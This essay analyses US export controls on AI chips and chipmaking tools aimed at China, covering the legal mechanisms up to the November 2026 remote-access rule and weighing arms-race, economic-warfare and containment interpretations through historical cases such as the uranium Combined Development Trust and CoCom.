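# Chip export controls and the AI rivalry: arms race, economic warfare or containment?

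## What the chip controls restrict and how they work

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the hardware used for artificial intelligence. Under an export control, a seller needs a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or customers. The American controls cover the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, the machines that make those chips and, since November 2026, computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers most of the rules.

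Politicians and journalists often describe the AI rivalry between the United States and China as an arms race, in which each side rapidly builds up military strength in reaction to the other. The chip controls fit that description awkwardly because they hold China back without adding to American strength. They might instead be economic warfare, which uses economic measures to weaken a rival, or containment, a long-term policy, usually with allies, of limiting a rival's power and reach without fighting it. They might also be prevention short of war, in which a state slows a rising rival by other means so that war does not come to seem the better choice. These theories lead to different expectations about how long the controls will last, what could end them and how China will respond.

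### Why AI depends on advanced chips

A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a company runs huge quantities of text or images through the model and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and a chip can do many of these operations at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games, suit this work well. Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, and the amount grows with the number of users. This computing power is usually called "compute".

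Older chips can do the same calculations as newer ones, but more slowly and with more electricity. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 400 watts. The H100, from 2022, performs about 990 trillion and draws 700 watts, which is roughly three times as many operations per chip and a little under twice as many per watt. A company that cannot get the newer chip can buy more of the older one, until money, electricity or the difficulty of connecting so many chips stops it. Losing access to the best chips is therefore like a steep rise in the price of computing for most uses, and closer to a ban only at the largest scale.

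### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Engineers use specialised software to lay out a chip's tens of billions of transistors, and usually send the design to another company to be made. In the factory, lithography machines use light to project the pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, while other machines deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

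At several of these stages so few firms or countries control supply that they can cut others off. Such a stage is a chokepoint.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Siemens EDA has a German parent |
| EUV lithography | ASML, the only seller | Netherlands |
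| Deposition, etching and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind it | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The United States does not hold all of these chokepoints. The two narrowest are EUV lithography, held by the Dutch company ASML, and advanced fabrication, held by Taiwan's TSMC. Yet ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, and TSMC cannot run a factory without American etching and inspection tools. This dependence gives American officials legal power over foreign firms, but the controls work much better when the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments cooperate.

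Withholding chips mainly affects what Chinese companies can train now, while withholding chipmaking machines affects how many chips China can make for itself later. A chip adds computing power as soon as someone installs it, but newer chips overtake it within a few years. A lithography machine can process wafers for a decade or more.

### The legal machinery

Exporters first have to know whether a chip falls under the controls at all, and for this BIS uses a number, "total processing performance" (TPP). Leaving some refinements aside, it is

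TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992. The H100 performs 990 trillion, for a TPP of a little under 16,000. BIS set its main threshold at 4,800, just below the A100. In 2022 the control applied only if a chip could also connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia promptly made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections and much the same processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed. It also added a test of performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many small chips that were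 each under the threshold.

A chip above the threshold needs a licence, and whether it can be exported then depends largely on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each sale on its merits. Moving from the first to the second can allow sales that were nearly banned, without changing the list of controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this change for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

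Other controls depend on the customer. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom exporters may not send American goods without a licence, even goods that others in the same country can buy freely. Since November 2023, a headquarters test has also applied to advanced chips, so sending them to a Chinese company's subsidiary requires a licence wherever the subsidiary is. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. "D:5" is the American list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

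The foreign direct product rule has the longest reach of the controls. American export law would ordinarily have little to do with a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. Under this rule, the law covers the chip if the company made it using certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them, and if the chip is going to a destination or customer that the rule covers. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the first condition is nearly always met. A foreign firm that ignores the rule risks fines and losing access to American goods.

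The controls also apply to some Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors could violate American export controls and lead to penalties as severe as imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

### From Huawei to the Diffusion Rule

The first controls targeted individual companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. It lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and replaced its board. The department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei could still have its own chip designs made in Taiwan. In May and August 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's orders, and TSMC stopped supplying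 the company that September.

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its controls from individual companies to the whole of China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, the new rules restricted China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, so some American engineers had to give up either their jobs or their citizenship.

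Later rules mostly closed gaps in earlier ones. In October 2023, along with the new chip thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its list of restricted chipmaking machines in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to the controls and extended its jurisdiction over further goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, after chips that TSMC had made for another Chinese designer turned up in a Huawei processor, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted unless they can establish otherwise.

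The most ambitious rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for close allies, caps for most other countries and a near-ban for China and other embargoed states. It also introduced a control on the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed AI models. Chip companies and several allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

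### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These rules left one large gap, remote access. A Chinese company could not buy a restricted chip for its subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent time on thousands of such chips in a Malaysian data centre, while the chips stayed there and only questions and results crossed the border. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that the export rules do not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud.

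The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) attaches a condition to the chips rather than simply declaring that renting them out is an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator also needs a licence. Those already serving such customers when the rule took effect must obtain one by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The rule is not an outright ban, since officials will review applications case by case.

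"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, either in one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips, which is far above the threshold. Small customers can work below it, but a serious AI developer could probably do very little.

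The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips shipped legally to one country end up in another. The quantities may be large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they draw. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS also warned governments that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American control system.

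The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the announcement. With both rules, American officials try to govern where computing power goes in third countries. The 2025 rule covered the whole world in tiers, whereas the 2026 rule singles out Chinese customers and five transit countries.

### What officials say the controls are for

In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned the American policy of keeping only a limited technological lead. Sullivan (2022), *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, describes the earlier approach as a "sliding scale" on which the country needed "to stay only a couple of generations ahead". For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

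Controls meant to keep the United States two generations ahead can loosen as American technology advances, because chips that were once the best become safe to sell. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, every Chinese improvement counts as a loss, and it is hard to say which chip would ever be old enough to sell.

Speaking at Brookings (2023), the Washington think tank, Sullivan also proposed limiting the controls to a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. This is compatible with the earlier statement, which was about how strongly to protect technologies rather than how many to protect. Officials have since expanded the controls, which covered chips and chipmaking machines in 2022, to include memory and rented computing power.

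The official reasons for the controls have remained military. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 controls as limits on China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". Its 2026 rule lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers, and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because they "do not pose the same national security threat". That exemption is some evidence that the military rationale shapes the rules, since a government trying to hurt Chinese business in general would have had little reason to grant it. But the same model can plan a cyberattack and write software for a bank, so a control on training restricts both uses. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster read all the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' compute for both military and civilian purposes. In Congress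 the language is more openly competitive. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

### Two ways to widen a lead

A country can gain on a rival through buildup, which adds to its own capability, or denial, which keeps the rival from getting something it needs. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan discussed export controls, a form of denial, and praised the CHIPS Act, a form of buildup that provides $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research.

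The United States can widen its compute lead over China by the same amount through building up its own supply or denying chips to China. Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 4, a gap of 6. The gap grows to 8 whether the United States adds 2 units or deprives China of 2. But buildup leaves the United States with three times as much compute as China, while denial leaves it with five times as much. To reach five to one by buildup alone, the United States would have to double its compute to 20 units. And if the worry is what China can do at all, such as train a model that helps design weapons, American buildup does not remove the danger, because China still has its 4 units.

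So denying chips to a rival can look like the better option for the side that is ahead, and it requires little government spending. But chip companies lose customers, firms in allied countries lose sales, and data centres in Malaysia or Brazil now need licences. Building up one's own capacity takes public or private money directly, but the resulting factories and computers are useful whatever the rival does.

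China could respond to an American building programme by matching it or by deciding that it has enough. But when a supplier cuts China off, doing nothing means falling behind, so China has strong reasons to find a substitute, evade the rules or withhold something the United States needs. Sullivan thought such a contest could be kept within bounds. He later summed up the Biden administration's approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid conflict.

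A building contest can slow when both sides tire of the expense or agree on limits, but it is less clear how denial ends. Denial lasts only as long as the chokepoint does, and if China learns to make the machines it lacks, the United States cannot easily regain that leverage. Washington could also lift the controls, as it did for ZTE once the company had paid. ZTE had terms to meet, but when Sullivan set the aim of the largest possible lead, he did not say how large a lead would be enough or what China could do to have the controls lifted.

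## The arms race view: denial as one move in a race

Rivals in an arms race rarely say how large a lead would be enough, because what each wants depends on what the other has. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined such a race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The strategist Colin Gray's article *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971) describes adversaries who rapidly increase or improve their weapons and shape their forces in light of what the other side has done and may do next. In *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), Buzan and Herring reserve the term for the extreme end of a scale. At the other end, states replace old weapons and keep up with new technology, as nearly all states do all the time.

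All of these definitions are about increases. Huntington's is the strictest, since it requires each state to keep raising its absolute military power from its own resources. He thought arming became so common in the nineteenth century because it let a state gain on a rival without taking anything from it. The great powers were running out of colonies to seize, but any industrial country could build ships. By Huntington's standard, a country that merely stops selling chips to its rival is not racing.

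Yet Huntington also wrote that each participant wants a favourable distribution of power, and that distribution changes when either side's share does. His history also leaves some room for treating denial as part of an arms race. He regarded the seventeenth-century pursuit of gold and silver as in some respects equivalent to later arms races, and noted that eighteenth-century states measured power in land, which a European ruler could usually gain only at someone else's expense. If compute now matters to power as money and land once did, a struggle over who gets the chips at least closely resembles an arms race.

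When supply is short, denying chips to a rival can also help a country build up its own computing capacity. TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips a year, so a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in Shenzhen may go to a data centre in Texas instead.

### The attempt to corner uranium

The nuclear arms race began with an attempt at denial. In June 1944, more than a year before the first atomic test, Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to secure uranium and thorium outside their own countries' territory. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, chaired the trust. The project needed uranium, and scientists thought thorium might one day serve as well. Groves also believed that rich uranium ore was so rare that whoever held the few good deposits could largely decide who would have atomic bombs after the war.

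The Trust started with the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which had by far the richest ore then known. In September 1944 the Belgian government promised the United States and Britain first claim on the Congo's uranium for years to come, and the mine's owner contracted to deliver 1,720 tons of uranium oxide. The Trust then pursued thorium in Brazil, India and the Dutch East Indies. Sweden, which had large quantities of low-grade uranium ore, refused to sign over any rights to it but agreed to control exports. In Germany, American bombers destroyed a uranium works at Oranienburg in March 1945 at Groves's request, because the Soviet army was about to reach it. A month later an Allied team carried off about 1,100 tons of ore from Stassfurt.

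At the end of 1945, Groves estimated that the Trust's members and partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium production and about two-thirds of its thorium. He expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

Groves had counted the mines then in operation, but a government that ignored cost could open others. The Soviet Union took ore from Czechoslovakia, Saxony and its own Central Asian republics, much of it too poor for any commercial mine, and used prisoners and conscripts to dig it. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide that the Allies had missed. One of them, Yulii Khariton, later said that this find saved about a year. Spies inside the American project supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The Trust may still have delayed the Soviet programme, since uranium was among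 its worst shortages in the first two years, but by far less than two decades.

The episode gives the arms race view good evidence that a state can pursue denial and buildup together. The Trust did both with the same purchases, because ore from the Congo went into American bombs. The chip controls match only the denial half, since American officials withhold chips from China without acquiring them, except when a shortage sends the chips to an American buyer instead.

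*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, several of which draw the same parallel and propose governing the supply of AI chips much as governments control fissile material. Denial may last longer than this comparison suggests. Uranium is fairly common, and the Soviet Union only had to find and mine it, whereas EUV lithography machines have to be manufactured, and only one company has learned to make them for sale.

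### Building as well as denying

The United States is building too, and most of the money is private. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors that it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together, these plans were about 70 per cent higher than the three companies' 2025 spending, which was just under $300 billion. Most of the money pays for AI data centres and the chips inside them, although Amazon's figure also includes warehouses and delivery. The CHIPS Act's $52 billion, spread over several years, is about a tenth of what the three companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

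People who build AI sometimes present the two approaches as a single policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that stresses the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that this spending is not on arms. He describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and says most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. He applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who looked for abnormal growth in two rivals' military spending at the same time. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, whereas in an arms race growth exceeds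 10 per cent and can reach 25. Scharre compares these rates with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a podcast interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarises, he puts the share at roughly 1 per cent.

Scharre's evidence does not quite fit the test he uses. Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows, but the 0.7 per cent figure is military AI's share of one year's defence budget, and a small item can grow quickly. Still, military AI spending could double and raise the whole defence budget by less than 1 per cent, so Scharre is right that military AI has not set off an arms race in Wallace's sense. He also anticipates the objection that most AI money is private. He answers that counting it would only weaken the case for calling this an arms race, since private companies are mostly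 not building weapons. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review also decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race.

Whether the rivalry meets Wallace's threshold then depends on whether data centres count as armament. If they do, spending by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta is growing several times faster than the threshold. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) accepts that neither country is spending abnormal sums on AI weapons, but defends "arms race" as an imperfect metaphor for states that compete because each feels threatened by the other's progress. That is reasonable, but a metaphor can describe the mood of a rivalry without helping to predict what the two governments will do next.

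Another difficulty for the arms race view is that the companies might spend just as much if China did not exist. Huntington excluded buildups with domestic causes, such as that of the American navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently unrelated to any particular rival. Amazon and Alphabet compete with each other for customers, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* attributes innovation and production in AI to the pursuit of profit. But Gray wrote in the opening of his 1971 article, reprinted in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, that a competitor probably cannot ignore what its opponent builds merely because it believes the opponent's reasons are domestic. Chinese planners likewise have to consider what the American government could do with an Amazon data centre, whatever Amazon's reasons for building it.

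### When one side's defence looks like an attack

International relations theorists call this kind of problem a security dilemma. One state does something to make itself safer, its neighbour becomes less safe and responds, and both may end up worse off, even if neither wanted a conflict. States already struggle to tell whether a rival's ordinary weapons are meant for defence or attack, since a tank can do either. With a technology like AI, they must first work out whether it is military at all.

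Kot's term for how easily a state can do this is "dual-use distinguishability". It depends partly on the technology, because the same GPU can train a translation system or a program that picks targets. Kot argues that it also depends on the country that has the technology, particularly on how far its private companies must serve the state's aims and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. If a company can refuse its government and sells nothing to the army, a foreign official has some grounds for believing that the company's chips will stay in civilian use. Otherwise, the official has to treat every chip as one that the army might use.

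Suppose a Chinese internet company orders ten thousand advanced GPUs. American officials cannot see what it will train and doubt that it could turn down a request from the People's Liberation Army, so they see refusing the sale as a precaution against a military threat. But the refusal also stops the company from building a shopping assistant or a tool for reading X-rays, so Chinese officials can fairly conclude that Washington wants to hold back the whole economy. If they respond by drawing chip companies closer to the state to replace the missing imports, civilian and military uses become even harder to separate, and American officials have more reason to refuse the next sale.

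The history of American controls since the 1990s fits this account fairly well. According to Kot, the United States long approved exports of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This required officials to know who would use the goods and for what. As the Chinese state tied companies and the armed forces more closely together, especially under Xi Jinping, American officials came to see the policy as unworkable. They replaced controls on particular users with restrictions on the whole country.

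Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot establish the theory. China also became much richer and stronger over these decades, and American officials might have tightened the controls out of fear of its power, no matter how well they could tell civilian uses from military ones. But the exemption for recommendation systems in the remote-access rule favours Kot's explanation, because BIS still separates the two where it thinks it can.

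Kot finds no agreement among scholars on whether the controls are defensive or offensive. They protect valuable technology from transfer to a rival, which sounds defensive, but they also undermine the rival's ability to build its own industry. American officials have insisted that the controls are defensive. In April 2023 the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, said that they were not designed to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. An expert on the chip industry told the *New York Times* that, five years earlier, he would have called such rules an act of war.

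### How denial could calm a race or feed it

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson built the best-known mathematical model of an arms race after the First World War. In it, each side adds arms in response to the other's, holds back because of the cost of those it already has, and has some standing grievance that would lead it to arm anyway. If x is one side's stock of arms and y the other's, then

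change in x = k·y − a·x + g

change in y = l·x − b·y + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, a and b measure how much each side's own arms burden it, and g and h are the grievances. The two stocks settle at steady levels if a·b is larger than k·l.

Richardson did not model export controls, but they fit easily into his model. Let k and l be 1, a and b be 2, and g and h be 3. Each side then ends up with 3 units of arms. Suppose that the first side imposes controls that make arming costlier for its rival, so that b rises from 2 to 3. The rival's stock settles at 1.8 units. The first side's own stock also falls, to 2.4, because it has fewer rival arms to react to, but it now has a lead. If the controls also anger the rival, so that its grievance h doubles from 3 to 6, both sides return to 3 units.

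These numbers are invented, and real governments do not react so mechanically. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, rejected the tight version of action and reaction, and thought it worth considering whether the concept of an arms race was "mainly metaphor". He argued that Soviet planners worked in five-year cycles and paid much more attention to the overall level of American defence spending than to any single American weapon. He still thought the superpowers were in an arms race, with the Soviet Union running and the United States only jogging. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it isolates the factual question of whether the controls have raised China's costs more than its determination.

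### Whether anyone is racing

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) reject the race metaphor altogether. AI has no finish line, as the space race had with the Moon, so a country that gets ahead has not won anything final. Their objection refutes the idea of AI as a sprint, which they have good reason to attack because politicians use it to argue against safety rules. But an arms race does not need a finish line. Britain and France competed over battleships for about twenty-five years in the middle of the nineteenth century and ended up back at roughly the three-to-two ratio they had started from.

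Their argument that discoveries leak is more damaging. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Companies also train their models on the answers of other companies' models. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the leader's discoveries reach its followers this quickly, moving faster mostly speeds up the followers too.

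Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads do last. The makers of EUV lithography machines and stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage rests on factories, enormous investment and skills that nobody can fully write down. A government that can block exports of machines but cannot keep ideas from leaking has more reason to rely on denial. Arbel and Tokson would probably answer that o1 shifted the contest from hardware towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate instead of following. That is only partly right, because chips still matter a great deal to models like o1, which use far more compute to answer each question than earlier models did.

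Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that either government has behaved like a racer. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which they take as a sign that it has not raced consistently. They also do not see China trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They therefore treat technology controls as something racers do, which supports the claim that denial is part of a race, even though they question whether this race exists.

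The point about the H200 is strong but not conclusive. Rivals' arms industries have done business with each other before. Britain's Vickers and Germany's Krupp belonged to the same syndicate for armour-plate patents around 1900, while their governments were competing to build battleships. But American officials themselves decided to allow exports of the H200, and a government that believed it was in a close race would need a good reason to let its rival buy better equipment than the rival could make. The remote-access rule came a month after Rendall and colleagues wrote and went in the opposite direction from the H200 decision, so the inconsistency they noticed continues.

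What Rendall and colleagues write about China is harder to reconcile with the arms race view. By Huntington's definition, each side in an arms race must be responding to the other, but they warn that China may come to feel it has to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is on. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that politicians who treat AI as a race invest in ways that look aggressive from Beijing, and so create the security dilemma they claim to be describing. If that is right, the United States could be starting an arms race that does not yet exist.

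### What should happen if it is a race

If the rivalry is an arms race, spending on AI and chips should rise sharply in both countries, with increases in one following increases in the other. Gray's account of Soviet planning suggests looking at totals over several years, since a government with five-year plans is unlikely to answer each American announcement with one of its own. Spending should also grow more than commercial demand would explain, because two booming industries could produce the same pattern without an arms race.

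Each government should also be reacting mainly to what the other can do. China would then expand its chip production because American models and data centres had become more powerful, and it would continue even if Washington lifted every control. If China is instead building mostly because American officials cut off its supply, the usual theory of arms races leaves out the main cause of the buildup. The two motives are hard to separate because American capability and restrictions have grown at the same time.

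Huntington also wrote that a state already ahead seldom tries to increase its lead from 2:1 to 3:1, because the extra safety is rarely worth the expense and the tension. An American government that wants as large a lead as possible is therefore an unusual participant in an arms race. Perhaps this is because denial costs the Treasury little, whereas Huntington was thinking of the cost of building more ships.

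Finally, if the two countries reach an agreement, it should limit both of them. Of the twelve completed races on Huntington's list, five ended in war, three ended in arms control, and the rest petered out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed ratios of battleships, and Argentina and Chile settled their border and restricted their navies in 1902. Such limits can suit the side that is behind. Gray thought that the Soviet Union gained from the 1972 treaty on missile defences because it stopped a competition in which the Soviets trailed by almost a decade. But the weaker side will probably refuse a limit that would keep it behind. According to one view in Hatz's review, this is why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

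For AI, a comparable agreement might cap the compute that either country uses to train a single model, with inspections in both. If China instead got access to chips by supplying minerals or buying farm goods, while the United States kept building as before, that would be a trade bargain, which arms race theory gives no reason to expect.

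## The economic warfare view: making the rival's progress cost more

Arms race theorists mostly count what each side builds, while writers on economic warfare are more concerned with what the building costs and when a country gains by raising its rival's costs. In his textbook *International Economics* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that export controls should reduce another country's military strength "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country that imposes them (quoted in Merton, *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*). He counted any loss of the imposing country's own military strength among those costs.

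By this standard a control can hurt its target and still be a mistake. Merton, an American diplomat, gives the example of commercial satellites. Congress tightened export controls on them in 1999 to keep the technology from China, but this strengthened European manufacturers. The American share of the world market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, before recovering to about half. Some of that fall may have come before the controls, since the comparison starts four years earlier. A country whose satellite industry shrinks also loses skills and suppliers that its armed forces use, and Schelling wanted officials to count that loss too.

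### Weakening a rival without making demands

Governments use the same tools for economic warfare and coercive sanctions, so the two are easy to confuse. Coercive sanctions are meant to change a rival's behaviour, and the sender lifts them if the rival complies. The historian Tor Egil Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, thought that scholars had confused the two when writing about CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members wanted to weaken Soviet military capabilities whatever Soviet leaders did, and did not expect the embargo to change those leaders' behaviour.

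Førland treats economic warfare as a continuum of policies that aim to weaken the economic base of an adversary's power. The chip controls fall somewhere in the middle. They cover far more than weapons and their parts, since most AI chips are used for civilian work, but they don't cover most trade between the United States and China.

Some historians would call the chip controls sanctions rather than warfare. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, reserve "warfare" for armed attacks on an economy, such as blockade and bombing, and call peaceful legal embargoes sanctions. That is a reasonable way to sort three centuries of cases, but it groups embargoes that make demands with those that make none, and the two should work quite differently.

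The United States imposed the October 2022 controls without making demands of China. The economist Noah Smith, writing that week in Noahpinion's *Biden declares economic war on the Chinese semiconductor industry*, was surprised that Biden had neither threatened the controls in advance nor kept them as a bargaining chip. A government seeking a concession would normally have done one or the other. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, described the aim as fatally undermining China's ability to make advanced chips, which would be an odd aim if the United States planned to restore the industry's access.

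Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, takes the same view of the controls under both Biden and Trump, calling them a strategy of attrition. He shows why the difference between attrition and deterrence matters using a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the United States wants to deter an invasion by threatening to cut China off, it should sell China as much American technology as possible now, so that the threat is frightening later. If it wants to make China less capable of invading, it should cut off the technology at once. A government cannot fully do both, because it cannot threaten to cut off chips it is already withholding.

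The two policies also need different measures of success. In *Economic Statecraft* (1985), the political scientist David Baldwin responded to the common criticism that sanctions fail because the target seldom gives in. He argued that influence comes in degrees, and that raising an adversary's costs has some value even if the adversary doesn't change course. He also insisted on comparing economic measures with the alternatives, since a weak embargo may still be better than a war or a diplomatic protest. *Between war and Commerce* (1988) notes that Baldwin was writing about a wide range of policies, including trade and foreign aid, but his argument suits economic warfare particularly well because an embargo that makes no demands can only succeed by raising costs.

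### Which goods hurt most to lose

Governments tend to draw up control lists by looking for goods with military uses. Economists have a different test, which Førland (1993) describes in *The History of Economic Warfare*. The most strategic good is the one that would be relatively most expensive for the adversary to make at home, because the adversary gains most from importing it. Suppose a country imports $1 billion of one product that it could make itself for $1.2 billion, and $1 billion of another that it could make only for $10 billion. Losing the first would cost it $200 million and losing the second would cost it $9 billion, even if only the first has a military use.

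This reasoning depends on a country being able to move resources between uses. If it imports goods it makes badly, it can put its engineers and money into what it makes well, including weapons. Førland adds that the imported good must contribute at least indirectly to military strength, though in a long conflict nearly all goods do.

Finished AI chips meet this test fairly well. China can design and make its own AI processors, but without the best chipmaking machines, its factories get fewer working chips from each wafer, and each chip is less powerful. Chinese companies can still get computing power, but they pay more for it.

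Blocking sales of EUV lithography machines raises a rival's costs much more. A country that cannot buy one has to develop the light source, the mirrors and the control software, along with suppliers for thousands of parts. The New York Times' *Biden Just Clobbered China's Chip Industry* (2022) reported that some chipmaking machines take years to build and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The older deep ultraviolet machines fall in between, because several firms know how to make them and a factory can use them for finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and produces more faulty chips.

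In *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition*, Kierzkowski (1988) showed that under the usual assumptions of trade theory, the harm from an embargo can never exceed what the country had gained from trade. Those assumptions include many competing producers and factories that can switch products immediately. An embargo does serious harm when one or a few producers dominate and the target country needs years to build its own industry. Lithography fits that description better than almost anything else China imports.

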